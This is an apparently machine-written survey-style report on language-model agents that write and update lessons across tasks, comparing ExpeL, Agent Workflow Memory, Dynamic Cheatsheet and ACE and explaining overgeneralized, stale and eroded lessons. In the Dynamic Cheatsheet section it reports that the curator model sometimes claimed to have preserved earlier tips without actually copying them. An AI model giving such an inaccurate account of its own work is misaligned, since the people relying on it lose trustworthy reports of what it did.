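# Overgeneralized and Stale Lessons in Language-Model Agents That Learn Across Tasks

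## How agents carry lessons from one task to the next

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks using a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The program gives the model a description of what a website, app or simulated room currently shows, and the model outputs a command. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next command. Some agents also write down short pieces of advice about what helped and what failed as they work through many tasks, and read that advice before starting a new one. This can improve their performance without retraining the model. It can also make their performance worse if they apply advice from one situation to others where it does harm, or keep following advice that was right before the tools or users changed.

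Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write one step of such an agent as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, which the agent draws from a probability distribution $\pi$. This distribution depends on the model's weights $\theta$, a fixed instruction $\mathcal{I}$, the current observation $o_t$, and the text $m_t$ that the agent has fetched from its memory store. An episode is one complete attempt at one task, and its record is called a trajectory. Luo and colleagues define a trajectory as the sequence of observations and actions $\langle (o_1,a_1), \dots, (o_T,a_T) \rangle$; a fuller record also includes the model's reasoning and the outcome.

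The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If they stay fixed, the model by itself carries nothing over from one episode to the next. The agent can still learn because, as the formula shows, a change in $m_t$ changes the distribution over actions while $\theta$ stays the same. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical advantages of changing the text instead of the weights: people can read what the agent has learned, new knowledge takes effect while the system runs, and several models can share it.

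In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents write a reflection after a failed attempt and keep the last few, usually one to three, for another try at the same task. In this report, a lesson is a note that serves other tasks. *ExpeL* (2023) draws insights from training tasks before a single try at unseen ones, and Agent Workflow Memory stores reusable sequences of steps. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a sheet of strategies and code snippets as it works, and ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) extends an itemized playbook. A note for a retry can mention the third drawer on the left, but a lesson for other tasks has to still apply when the room, object and wording change, so the agent must decide which details of the episode to keep.

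### The learning loop

The systems differ in detail but repeat the same loop: act, judge the outcome, extract a lesson, merge it into the store, and select which lessons to show the agent next. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that IBM uses in its own products. The paper's figures for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, give an idea of the scale.

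The agent first works through practice tasks. The IBM team kept all 147 trajectories, both successes and failures. The memory will lack whatever the practice tasks leave out. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent puzzles from a single narrow family and found that its memory came to fit those puzzles. Its performance held on exact repetitions but collapsed on simple variations.

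A test program, a user, or the model itself then judges whether the episode succeeded. The IBM pipeline uses the benchmark's own checker, never the model's account of how it did. An agent doing office work may have no such checker, and if a failure is mistaken for a success, the resulting lesson teaches the failed approach. Even a correct verdict applies to the episode as a whole, so a lesson in the prompt can share credit for a success it did not cause, whether the agent ignored the lesson or succeeded despite it.

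In the extraction step, a language model reads the trajectory and writes the advice. In IBM's case, it wrote one to three short lessons per episode, 290 in total. This is partly guesswork because, as *Hippo* (2026) points out, a trace of actions does not directly show what the agent should learn from it. If the agent opened three cupboards and then succeeded, the trajectory does not show whether opening them mattered. The model may therefore omit an essential condition or keep an incidental detail.

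The next step is consolidation, in which a language model turns trajectories or existing lessons into fewer, more general ones. This is needed because near-duplicates accumulate. An agent that meets the same difficulty in five tasks, for example, can record five versions of the same advice. The IBM pipeline groups similar lessons and merges two of them only if following one amounts to following the other. It reduced 290 lessons to 191 and recorded the support for each, meaning the number of separately derived lessons behind it. Of the 191 lessons, 144 had a support of one. Other systems restrict the model less and let it replace the text of existing entries, which is called in-place rewriting. Consolidation can damage lessons if the model combines episodes that only look alike, or if a rewrite loses detail that later rewrites cannot restore.

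Before a new task, the agent receives either all the stored lessons or a selection of them. IBM's selective mode always includes lessons with a support of three or more and adds others whose source task resembles the new one. This works only if each lesson still has its provenance, the record of the episodes it came from. The typical failure at this stage is giving the agent a sound lesson for a task where it doesn't apply.

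A lesson may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without obvious signs, since a text can be wrong and still look highly relevant to the task. A similarity search will therefore keep retrieving it. The agent then draws new lessons from episodes that the old ones may have harmed.

### The faults on one example

Suppose a household robot heats lasagne in a steel tin and the microwave throws sparks. The robot then writes this lesson: "If food is in a metal container, move it to a ceramic dish before microwaving it." A lesson's applicability conditions are the circumstances in which following it helps. This lesson includes both of its conditions, a metal container and a microwave.

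Suppose the robot had written only "Move food to a ceramic dish before heating it." This lesson is overgeneralized, meaning it is stated more broadly than the conditions under which it holds. When told to warm soup on the stove, the robot pours the soup from a steel pan into a ceramic dish, which cracks over the burner. A lesson with too much detail is overspecified, meaning it is tied so closely to one past case that it helps with almost no other. If the robot had written "Move the lasagne from steel tin 2 to the blue dish on shelf 3," it would have no lesson to apply when a curry arrives in a foil tray.

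The original sentence would become stale if the household bought new ceramic dishes with gilded rims, which spark in a microwave as steel does. The sentence was correct when the robot wrote it, but it would now be wrong without a word having changed. A careful reader could have caught the overgeneralized version on the first day, but the original had no error to catch until the dishes changed.

Rewriting a memory can introduce new faults. Brevity bias is the tendency of automatic prompt or memory optimization to drift toward short, generic text. The robot's lesson might become "Use suitable containers," which is harmless at the stove but doesn't help the robot use the microwave safely. Context collapse is the sudden loss of most of a memory's content when a language model rewrites all of it. For example, the model might reduce two hundred kitchen lessons to one paragraph about safety and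 tidiness, losing the metal container along with nearly every other detail. Erosion is the gradual loss of a memory's usefulness over many updates, even when its size stays the same. After a month of nightly revisions, the robot might still have two hundred lessons, but with "metal container" changed to "old container" and "ceramic dish" to "clean dish," so it causes sparks in the microwave again. A word count would reveal the collapse immediately but miss the erosion.

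Negative transfer occurs when lessons from other tasks make an agent do worse on a task than it would have done without them. The term describes the effect on the score, whatever fault caused it, so identifying it requires comparing the agent's scores with and without the lessons.

### Where researchers test the lessons

Most of the measurements come from five simulated environments.

AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including email, payments and shopping, in which the agent completes errands by writing Python code. Task-goal completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks that pass every check. Scenario-goal completion (SGC) is a stricter measure, the percentage of scenarios in which the agent solves every variant. Jayaram and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory and measured a TGC of 79.8 and an SGC of 64.3.

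Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form, such as cleaning an object and putting it in a given place. It has six types of task. One of its two evaluation sets has 134 tasks, all set in rooms that do not occur in training. The usual score is the percentage of tasks completed.

In *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the agent searches a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products for one that fits a written request. The episode ends when it buys something. The task score is the average reward times 100, with partial credit for matching some of the requested attributes, options and price, while the success rate counts only purchases that earn the full reward. The best agent of 2022 had a task score of 62.4 but a success rate of 28.7%.

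*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum, set in a text world of ten locations where the agent melts substances, wires circuits and grows plants. It scores each task from 0 to 1 and gives credit for subgoals such as turning on the stove, so an agent can earn points on an experiment it never finishes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream specifically to study memory. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the agent must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzle generator combines one of six ways of picking out objects (such as those inside a frame) with one of seven changes to them (such as a new colour). Because the researchers know the rule behind every puzzle and can supply correct solutions, they can see when the agent merges lessons that do not belong together.

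### Baselines and repeated runs

Measuring how much memory helps an agent requires a no-memory baseline, which is the score the same agent gets on the same tasks with an empty store. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests agents while their tools change, an agent passes 38.6% of tasks with structured memory, 33.0% when it rereads raw trajectories, and 30.2% with no memory. The distilled lessons therefore add 8.4 percentage points over no memory and 5.6 over raw trajectories. Memory can also lower an agent's score below the baseline. *Hippo* reports a memory whose benefit grew at first, then shrank as experience accumulated without consolidation, and finally turned into a loss.

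The no-memory baseline has to use the same scaffold (the surrounding program and prompt) as the agent with memory. Jayaram and colleagues nearly published a misleading comparison because they had used different scaffolds. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a TGC of 89.3 with their memory and 80.4 with ACE. But the ACE agent used a different prompt template and scored 72.0 without memory, while theirs scored 79.8. Their memory therefore added 9.5 points and ACE added 8.4, so most of the gap between the final scores came from the different starting scores.

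An agent with an empty memory store is not always a strong enough baseline. *EvoMemBench* (2026) finds that agents without a memory system remain highly competitive when they have a long context, which lets the prompt hold a great deal of raw text. *Hippo* proposes direct retries under a comparable budget as a further control. This is sound because a system that attempts each task several times to collect lessons uses effort that an agent without memory could use to try again. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) includes both an agent that retains nothing and one that sees its recent history unsummarized, holds settings and random seeds constant across methods, and checks separately whether new evidence leads an agent to revise a rule that used to work.

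Evaluations need repeated runs because the same agent gives different results from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a benchmark of software repairs. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and the spread persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Many claimed improvements are no larger than that. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on the same benchmark, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

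On AppWorld, Jayaram and colleagues saw roughly 32 of 168 tasks change between pass and fail across identical runs, while the total number passed hardly changed. They now treat any difference below about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise. Their own method had led ACE by 1.2 points on a weaker model, but a second run of the same configuration scored 54.8, the same as ACE. Most of their other results still come from single runs, so small differences in those results may also be noise.

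Repeated runs also help researchers avoid blaming memory for failures that occur without it. This error can arise when they test memory on tasks that an agent has already solved and assume that, without memory, it would solve them all again. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 33 such puzzles and ran GPT-5.4 on them ten times without memory. It solved every puzzle at least once, but its average in a single run was 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. After one pass of memory updates, the average was 55.1%, a drop within the ordinary variation between runs. However, 11 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in every run with the memory, a loss that was not visible in the average.

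## How four systems write and update their lessons

ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE differ in how they let a language model change the stored lessons after a task. In ExpeL, the model can add, reword and vote on individual lessons. In Agent Workflow Memory, it can only add them. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, it rewrites the whole document each time, while in ACE it proposes additions and ordinary code inserts them. These permissions largely determine how the lessons can go wrong. For example, a model that can't change old entries won't make them vaguer, but it also can't correct their errors.

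### ExpeL: a list of lessons with votes

ExpeL, from 2023, learns in a separate training stage. The agent attempts each training task with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. If it fails, it writes a reflection and tries again, with at most three retries. Every trajectory, failed or successful, goes into a pool. The retries add more successes to the pool, as well as pairs of failed and successful trajectories for the same task.

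A language model then turns the pool into lessons, which the paper calls insights. In the original experiments this was GPT-4, while the agent itself ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 first reads one failed and one successful trajectory from the same task and looks for what made the difference. After going through all such pairs, it reads groups of successes from different tasks (eight at a time for ALFWorld, four for WebShop) and looks for habits they share. Each call also includes the current list of lessons, which starts out empty. The model can respond with up to four commands, and no more than one for any existing lesson:

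- ADD puts a new lesson on the list.
- EDIT replaces the text of an existing lesson.
- UPVOTE endorses a lesson that is strongly relevant to the task.
- DOWNVOTE marks a lesson that contradicts or duplicates another.

Each lesson has an importance count. It starts at 2, rises by 1 with every UPVOTE or EDIT, and falls by 1 with every DOWNVOTE. After $u$ upvotes, $e$ edits and $d$ downvotes, the count is therefore

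$$c = 2 + u + e - d$$

and the program deletes the lesson as soon as $c$ reaches 0. A new lesson survives one mistaken downvote but not two. A lesson with two upvotes and one edit has a count of 5, so the model would have to downvote it five times to remove it. *ExpeL* justifies the count as a safeguard, since even a successful trajectory can contain poor choices and suggest a bad lesson.

ExpeL's vote count is a weak guide to whether a lesson works. An EDIT changes a lesson's text but keeps its votes, so a high count can consist mostly of votes for an earlier wording. A downvote is ambiguous because the model uses the same command for wrong lessons and redundant ones. The model also votes without testing the lesson on new tasks. Jayaram and colleagues describe ExpeL's count as a model's vote on quality and contrast it with support, the number of separate derivations of a lesson in their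 own system. Neither number measures whether agents that followed the lesson succeeded.

An EDIT can also lose detail. The prompt includes instructions to edit any rule that is "not general enough" or can otherwise be improved, to keep every rule concise, and to leave the original trials out of the text. The list keeps only the latest wording. The old trajectories remain in the pool, but the algorithm does not record which ones a lesson came from, so an edited lesson is hard to check against its source.

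But general wording can be useful. An ALFWorld agent ran out of time searching drawers, countertops and cabinets for a pan. With a lesson to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it, the agent looked on the stove burners first.

After training, ExpeL's list of lessons no longer changes. Before each test task, the agent receives every lesson on the list, along with successful trajectories from the tasks most similar to the new one. On ALFWorld, ExpeL completed 59% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 40% for the same agent without memory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 28% to 39%.

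These gains come from lessons and example trajectories together, and ExpeL's developers also tested each alone. Trajectories helped more on ALFWorld, scoring 55% against 50% for lessons, but lessons helped more on HotpotQA, scoring 36% against 31%. The quality of the lessons also depended heavily on which model wrote them and what it was shown. When GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4 wrote the lessons, the full system's HotpotQA score was 32%. When GPT-4 saw the agent's own reflections as well as the trajectories, the score was 29%, almost back to the baseline. The developers suspect that the reflections sometimes contained invented explanations, which misled the model writing the lessons.

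### Agent Workflow Memory: routines that accumulate

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a memory for agents that use websites. The memory stores workflows, each with a short description of a goal and a series of steps. Each step contains a description of the page at that point, the agent's reasoning, and the action as code.

A language model creates workflows by reading one or more trajectories and picking out routines that could recur. It is prompted to choose routines smaller than the whole task and to replace specific details with placeholders. For example, it can extract a routine for searching Amazon from the task "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address" and replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder for the product name. The agent can then use the routine to search for another product, such as a lamp.

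The system runs in two ways. Offline, the model reads all the training examples for a website in one prompt and produces a set of workflows that stays the same throughout testing. Online, there are no training examples, and the agent learns from the test tasks as it works through them. After task $t$, a language model acting as evaluator looks at the trajectory $e^t$ and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. If $I$ is the model call that extracts workflows, the memory $M$ changes as follows:

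$$M^{t+1} = \begin{cases} M^t + I(e^t) & \text{if the evaluator outputs } 1 \\ M^t & \text{if it outputs } 0 \end{cases}$$

The store can therefore only grow. Old workflows keep their exact wording, which protects them from bad rewrites, but workflows from failures that the evaluator mistook for successes also stay. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such workflows lower performance. The agent can also build on earlier workflows. On a map website, it first learned to find a place by name and then used those steps in a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code. An error in the shorter workflow could spread to the longer one. The agent stores nothing from attempts that the evaluator marks as failures, so it learns no lessons about what to avoid.

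This system loses information only when the model first writes the workflow. Wang and colleagues give the example of booking a flight, where a user types "New York" and the website sometimes displays a list of nearby airports. A workflow with a placeholder for the city and a fixed series of steps doesn't allow for that choice. The problem was clearest in a variant of the system that turns each workflow into a single command, because the program then runs all the steps without checking the page in between. An agent that reads the workflow as advice can still depart from it, but it may not notice when it should. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, workflows raised the share of steps in which GPT-4 chose the right page element from 41.6% to 50.6%, but its score for what it then did with the element fell from 60.6 to 57.3. The researchers think the workflows may have biased the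 agent toward actions that did not suit the page.

The main result came from WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on five websites. With GPT-4 and online learning, the agent completed 35.5% of them. BrowserGym, the best published system without human-written instructions for these sites, had completed 23.5%, which gives the paper its headline figure of a 51.1% relative improvement. But BrowserGym also received the raw code of each page, while the agent with workflows received only a structured outline. When Wang and colleagues restricted BrowserGym to the outline, it completed 15.0%. This score is closer to a true no-memory baseline, and the gain over it is 20.5 percentage points instead of 12.0.

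WebArena creates many of its tasks by filling in the same template with different details, so an agent could gain a lot from near-repetitions. To check this, the researchers kept only one task per template. On these tasks, the agent with workflows scored 33.2% and the restricted BrowserGym scored 20.5%. The gap was smaller than on the full benchmark, but most of the benefit carried over to new kinds of task.

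It is less clear that the language model's careful abstraction was responsible. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple rule-based method that removed duplicate action sequences and invalid steps and left the rest unchanged. It scored 35.6% on WebArena, practically the same as the language model's workflows. On Mind2Web, the language model's version did slightly better, with 45.1% of steps correct against 43.4%.

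### Dynamic Cheatsheet: one document, written again each time

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a single document of strategies, formulas and code snippets to use on a series of problems. Most of the tests used self-contained questions, such as competition mathematics problems, rather than tasks with many actions.

In the cumulative variant, the model solves problem $x_i$ with the current document $M_i$ in its prompt and produces an answer $\tilde{y}_i$. A second call, usually to the same model with different instructions, then writes the next version of the document:

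$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{Gen}$ is the generator, which solves the problem, and $\mathrm{Cur}$ is the curator, which updates the memory. The curator can add a strategy, correct an old one, or replace it with a better one. It is never given the correct answer, so it has to assess the quality of the solution itself.

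The curator's output replaces the old document completely, so to add one tip to a document of forty, the curator has to write out all forty-one. Any tip it leaves out is lost, even if the omission was accidental. Suzgun and colleagues found that the model sometimes didn't copy the existing tips and instead wrote a remark to the effect that it had preserved them. On the next problem, the model receives only the new document, so the remark refers to text it no longer has. The researchers explain that language models are better at reading long texts than at writing equally long ones, and they suggest keeping the entries in a database so that the model doesn't have to reproduce them.

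A second variant adds retrieval. Before the model answers, the program finds the three earlier problems most similar to the new one, along with the answers the model gave. The curator updates the document with these examples, $R_i$, in view, and only then does the generator solve the problem:

$$M_i = \mathrm{Cur}(M_{i-1}, x_i, R_i), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i)$$

The curator still writes the whole document, but the program stores the earlier problems and answers separately from it. A detail dropped from the document can therefore return when a similar problem comes up. An old mistake can return the same way, because the stored answers aren't marked as right or wrong.

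The best-known result is for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the retrieval variant. Early in the series it had written a short Python program that tries every combination, and it reused the program from the document on later puzzles. The same code solves every puzzle, which makes this a nearly ideal case for a shared lesson. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%.

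On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 23.3% with a plain prompt to 50.0% with the cumulative variant. Part of that increase came from the new prompt's detailed instructions on solving problems and running code. With these instructions and an empty document, Claude scored 36.7%. The exam has 30 questions, so Claude answered 7 correctly with the plain prompt, 11 with the detailed instructions, and 15 with the memory as well. GPT-4o scored 36.7% with both the empty document and the cumulative variant.

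Memory also lowered some scores. On 250 engineering questions from a professional-level test, GPT-4o answered 51.6% correctly with no memory (an empty document), 44.0% with the cumulative variant, and 51.2% with the retrieval variant.

### ACE: additions that code inserts

ACE, also from 2025, keeps its lessons in a playbook of separate entries called bullets. Zhang and colleagues designed it after seeing a single rewrite shrink a large document to almost nothing. They divided the work among three roles, and the same language model can play all three.

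The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt. The Reflector reads the resulting trajectory and identifies what went wrong or right, revising its analysis up to five times. The Curator compares this analysis with the existing playbook and writes only what is missing. A program that uses no language model then gives each new entry an identifier and inserts it under the right heading. Because no model has to copy out the existing entries, copying errors can't delete them.

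In a worked example from ACE's prompts, the task is to add up payments between roommates. The Generator's code searches the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and "utilities" and gets a total of 79 instead of 1,068. The Reflector is given the code, the failed test and a correct solution, and concludes that the agent should have found the roommates in the phone's contact list. The Curator then returns a command to add a bullet with the advice to always use the contacts for relationships and never infer them from other data.

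Each bullet also has two counters, which record how often it was helpful and harmful. The Reflector is supposed to label the bullets after an attempt, and the program updates the totals. Because these labels refer to an actual attempt at a task, they are better evidence than ExpeL's votes, but they still depend on a model's judgment about which bullet caused the result. The published prompt for AppWorld includes an instruction to label the bullets, but its required output format has no field for the labels. The prompt for financial questions does include that field.

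The published Curator prompts offer a single command, ADD. If a bullet turns out to be wrong, the Curator can't reword it and can only add another that contradicts it, so the agent then reads both. The program removes bullets by looking for near-duplicates and pruning the playbook when it grows too long. It finds duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.

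ACE could lose a condition during this comparison. "Move food to a ceramic dish before microwaving it" and "Move food to a ceramic dish before heating it on the stove" have almost the same words, but the second one breaks dishes. A program that treats them as duplicates could keep either. Zhang and colleagues tested three similarity thresholds on FiNER, a task that involves labelling figures in financial reports. Overall accuracy was 77.0%, 73.9% and 78.6% at thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%, compared with 70.7% without ACE. Accuracy improved at all three thresholds, but with no steady trend, and it doesn't measure whether any particular lesson lost its conditions.

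ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's task-goal completion on AppWorld's standard test set from 63.7 to 76.2 after learning from training tasks with known solutions. The average of both completion measures across the standard and harder test sets rose from 42.4 to 59.4. Without the solutions, task-goal completion on the standard set still reached 75.0, because the agent could see whether its code ran. When the agents learned during the test itself, ACE averaged 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored higher only on scenario-goal completion on the standard set, with 58.9 to ACE's 53.6.

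Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE without incremental updates, the most direct test of how much the type of update matters. Task-goal completion then reached only 67.3, a loss of 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE had gained. That is about 15 of the 168 test tasks, well above the five or so that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise.

Adding bullets safely doesn't help if the bullets are wrong. When ACE learned during the FiNER test without the correct answers, its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the model alone. Dynamic Cheatsheet also scored below the model alone, at 68.3%. Unlike AppWorld, FiNER gives the agent no error message to learn from when it mislabels part of a financial report.

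### IBM's re-run of ACE

The four sets of results don't show which system is best, because they come from different models, tasks and baselines. In 2026, Jayaram and colleagues at IBM ran ACE and their own memory system on AppWorld with the same model and test tasks, which allows a closer comparison of those two. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to the model in the original ACE experiments.

With a playbook of 106 entries, ACE again improved task-goal completion, this time by 8.4 points. The gain is smaller than the 12.5 points Zhang and colleagues had reported, but the newer model also started from a higher score. The agent used 634,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per task with the playbook and 221,000 without it, because the whole playbook is part of the prompt at every step.

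The financial cost may not rise as steeply, because providers can store the part of a prompt that stays the same and charge less for reusing it. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from such a cache, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

IBM's own system scored higher than ACE, but mostly because its agent started from a higher score. The stricter measure, scenario-goal completion, shows the same pattern:

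| Agent on AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, task-goal completion | 72.0 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| IBM, task-goal completion | 79.8 | 89.3 | 9.5 |
| ACE, scenario-goal completion | 57.1 | 73.3 | 16.2 |
| IBM, scenario-goal completion | 64.3 | 80.4 | 16.1 |

ACE's prompt differed from IBM's in having a slot for the playbook and a longer set of worked examples. The two gains in task-goal completion differ by only 1.1 points, or about two tasks out of 168. On scenario-goal completion, ACE's gain is 0.1 points larger. The results therefore give no reason to think that IBM's lessons were better than ACE's.

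The comparison is imperfect even after subtracting the baselines, because an agent that already completes 80% of tasks has fewer failures left to fix, and those may be harder. IBM had a much larger advantage in tokens than in accuracy, using 263,000 per task to ACE's 634,000. Some of the token difference also comes from the prompts, because ACE's agent used 73,000 more tokens per task even without a playbook.

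### The four types of update

The table lists what each system can do to lessons it has already stored. For ACE, it follows the published prompts.

| System | Rewrite all | Edit entries | Append | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | No | Yes, the model can replace a lesson's text | Yes | Yes, when the importance count reaches 0 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | No | No | Yes; online, only after the evaluator reports a success | No |
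| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes, for every problem | Only within the rewrite | Only within the rewrite | Yes, whenever the rewrite omits something |
| ACE | No | Only the helpful and harmful counters | Yes, the model writes the entry and code inserts it | Yes, code removes near-duplicates and prunes long playbooks |

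## How a lesson loses the conditions under which it holds

Written out in full, a lesson has the form "if C, do A", where A is an action and C is the set of conditions under which it helps. C usually has several parts:

$$C = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so every part must be true before the agent acts. The kitchen robot's rule about ceramic dishes had two parts, a metal container and a microwave. Removing a part makes a lesson apply to more tasks, which improves the lesson if the part was incidental, like the lasagne, but overgeneralizes it if the part mattered. The opposite fault is an overspecified lesson, whose C includes parts that made no difference.

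A model that writes lessons has to remove some conditions, and choosing which ones is difficult. Removing conditions can help. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* reports that short written heuristics transferred to new tasks better than example trajectories did. The heuristics also raised the success rate on the Gaia2 benchmark by 7.8% over an agent without them.

### What a missing condition costs

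Suppose a lesson holds in a share $p$ of the tasks where the agent follows it. In those tasks it adds $g$ points to the score on average, and in the others it costs $h$ points. Its net value per task is then

$$V = pg - (1-p)h$$

Take the invented figures $g = 10$ and $h = 15$. If the lesson holds in 80% of the tasks, its value is $8 - 3 = +5$ points. If it holds in only half of them, the value is $5 - 7.5 = -2.5$. Setting $V$ to zero gives the break-even share:

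$$p^* = \frac{h}{g+h} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.6$$

The break-even share depends on how bad the mistakes are. If following the lesson where it doesn't hold only wasted a step and lost 2 points, the lesson would be worth having even if it held in just 17% of tasks.

The formula covers only the tasks in which the agent follows the lesson, so the total effect also depends on how many of those there are. Suppose that an agent faces 100 tasks and that the action helps in 40 of them. With the same $g$ and $h$, four versions of the lesson have these effects:

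| Version of the lesson | Tasks where the agent follows it | Tasks where it helps | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an incidental detail | 10 | 10 | +100 |
| Has exactly the right conditions | 40 | 40 | +400 |
| Lacks one necessary condition | 50 | 40 | +250 |
| Lacks two necessary conditions | 80 | 40 | −200 |

The version that lacks one condition still scores higher than both an empty memory and the overspecified version. A researcher who looked only at the total would see an improvement and miss the 150 points lost by applying the lesson in ten unsuitable tasks. The formula also leaves out interactions between lessons, which occur in practice.

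### Grouping tasks that do not belong together

A model has to decide which episodes to compare before it can write down what they have in common. If it combines episodes that call for different actions, it can easily leave out the condition that separates them.

In ARC-AGI Stream, Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted the memory updates that combined puzzles from different families, which differ in how they pick out objects. When the agent had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it routinely combined families by mistake. When it could keep the original solutions instead, it held examples of all six families, but only after 71 steps, or 568 puzzles. The researchers conclude that the model can tell the families apart and that forced abstraction overrides this ability. Their evidence for the mistakes is stronger than their evidence for the ability, since an agent can keep an example from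 each family without being able to sort every new puzzle correctly.

Sorting the episodes in advance helps. On ALFWorld, memories the model built separately for each type of chore worked better than one it built from all types together.

Unrelated tasks can also have only trivial things in common. After GPT-5-mini had worked through 200 puzzles from the six families, the first entry in its store was advice to copy the grid before changing it. This advice is reasonable in any program of this kind, so $p$ is close to 1. But it doesn't help the agent find the rule behind a puzzle, so $g$ is close to 0.

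### Interference between related tasks

Even when the groups are right, a lesson from one type of task can mislead the agent on a similar type. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this interference. In ALFWorld's Pick&Place chores, the agent finds an object and puts it somewhere. In Pick-Clean-Place, it also has to wash the object on the way. A lesson such as "take the object straight to its destination" is right for the first type but wrong for the second, because it omits the condition that the object needs no treatment first.

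To test for interference, the researchers had GPT-5-nano build a memory from Pick&Place episodes alone. They saved copies after 1, 20, 50 and 100 rounds of consolidation, and ran one more round from each. The more rounds the model had spent on Pick&Place, the more its memory interfered with the cleaning chores. The researchers attribute this to repeated abstraction, which they say removed the lessons' preconditions. Lack of space may also have contributed, because the memory could hold only 50 entries and Pick&Place lessons had been filling it for up to 100 rounds.

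A second experiment used a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. At each task, the researchers compared a memory that the model distilled from that task alone with a cumulative memory that it consolidated from that task and all the earlier ones. The cumulative memory ended 203 points behind. The paper doesn't define these points, but if they are a total over the 15 tasks, the gap averages about 13.5 per task.

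A language-model judge then labelled every entry in the two memories. Overgeneralized entries accumulated about five times as fast in the cumulative memory as in the other, and entries labelled garbage, meaning vague or malformed, accumulated about 20 times as fast. Both gaps widened with every task.

Part of the difference may arise because a fresh memory can leave unstated which task a lesson applies to. If a store contains only lessons from a single boiling task and the agent uses it only for boiling, the entry "turn on the heat source and wait" is safe. In a store for 15 tasks, the same entry is overgeneralized, because the agent may read it before a freezing task. Joining the stores removes the implied condition that the task is boiling, even if the model copies every word correctly.

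The judge's categories are also less distinct than the ratios suggest. One of its examples of an overgeneralized entry is that focusing on the target substance "should be" necessary to change its state, and one of its examples of garbage is the same sentence with "may be". The judge rated only the text of the entries, so its labels don't show how many of the 203 points were lost because of the overgeneralized ones.

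### Too little variety

A narrow series of tasks makes it hard to tell which conditions matter. If the kitchen robot has only ever seen sparks from lasagne in steel tins, its experience fits a rule about steel and a rule about lasagne equally well. It needs a contrasting case, such as lasagne in a glass dish, to tell which rule is right. ExpeL's pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task can provide such a contrast, though two attempts usually differ in many ways at once.

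*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) discusses the general problem of spurious patterns, which are features that occur together with an outcome without causing it. When a model picks up such a pattern in a single conversation, the error normally ends with the conversation, but an agent that has written the pattern into memory can retrieve it before every later task.

This is probably why the agent described earlier, which saw only one family of puzzles, failed on simple variations of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this overfitting and attribute it to the model abstracting the puzzles' surface features instead of the strategy for solving them.

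Lessons can also become too vague, even when the series is narrow. The researchers also showed GPT-5-mini a single puzzle, in which the solver had to recolour the largest object, and had it rewrite its memory 50 times. After the first round, the lesson still mentioned "max size" as an example of what to measure. By round 50, it included advice to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no attribute named. Because the puzzle never changed, the model had no new evidence for dropping size, and rewriting alone made the lesson vaguer.

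### A heating rule and a mug rule

One of the overgeneralized ScienceWorld entries is that "a lighter, fire source, or oven" may be necessary when the agent has to change the state of a substance. This entry has a condition, but C is missing the direction of the change, which could be freezing as well as melting or boiling. An agent that has to freeze water meets the stated condition and could go looking for a lighter.

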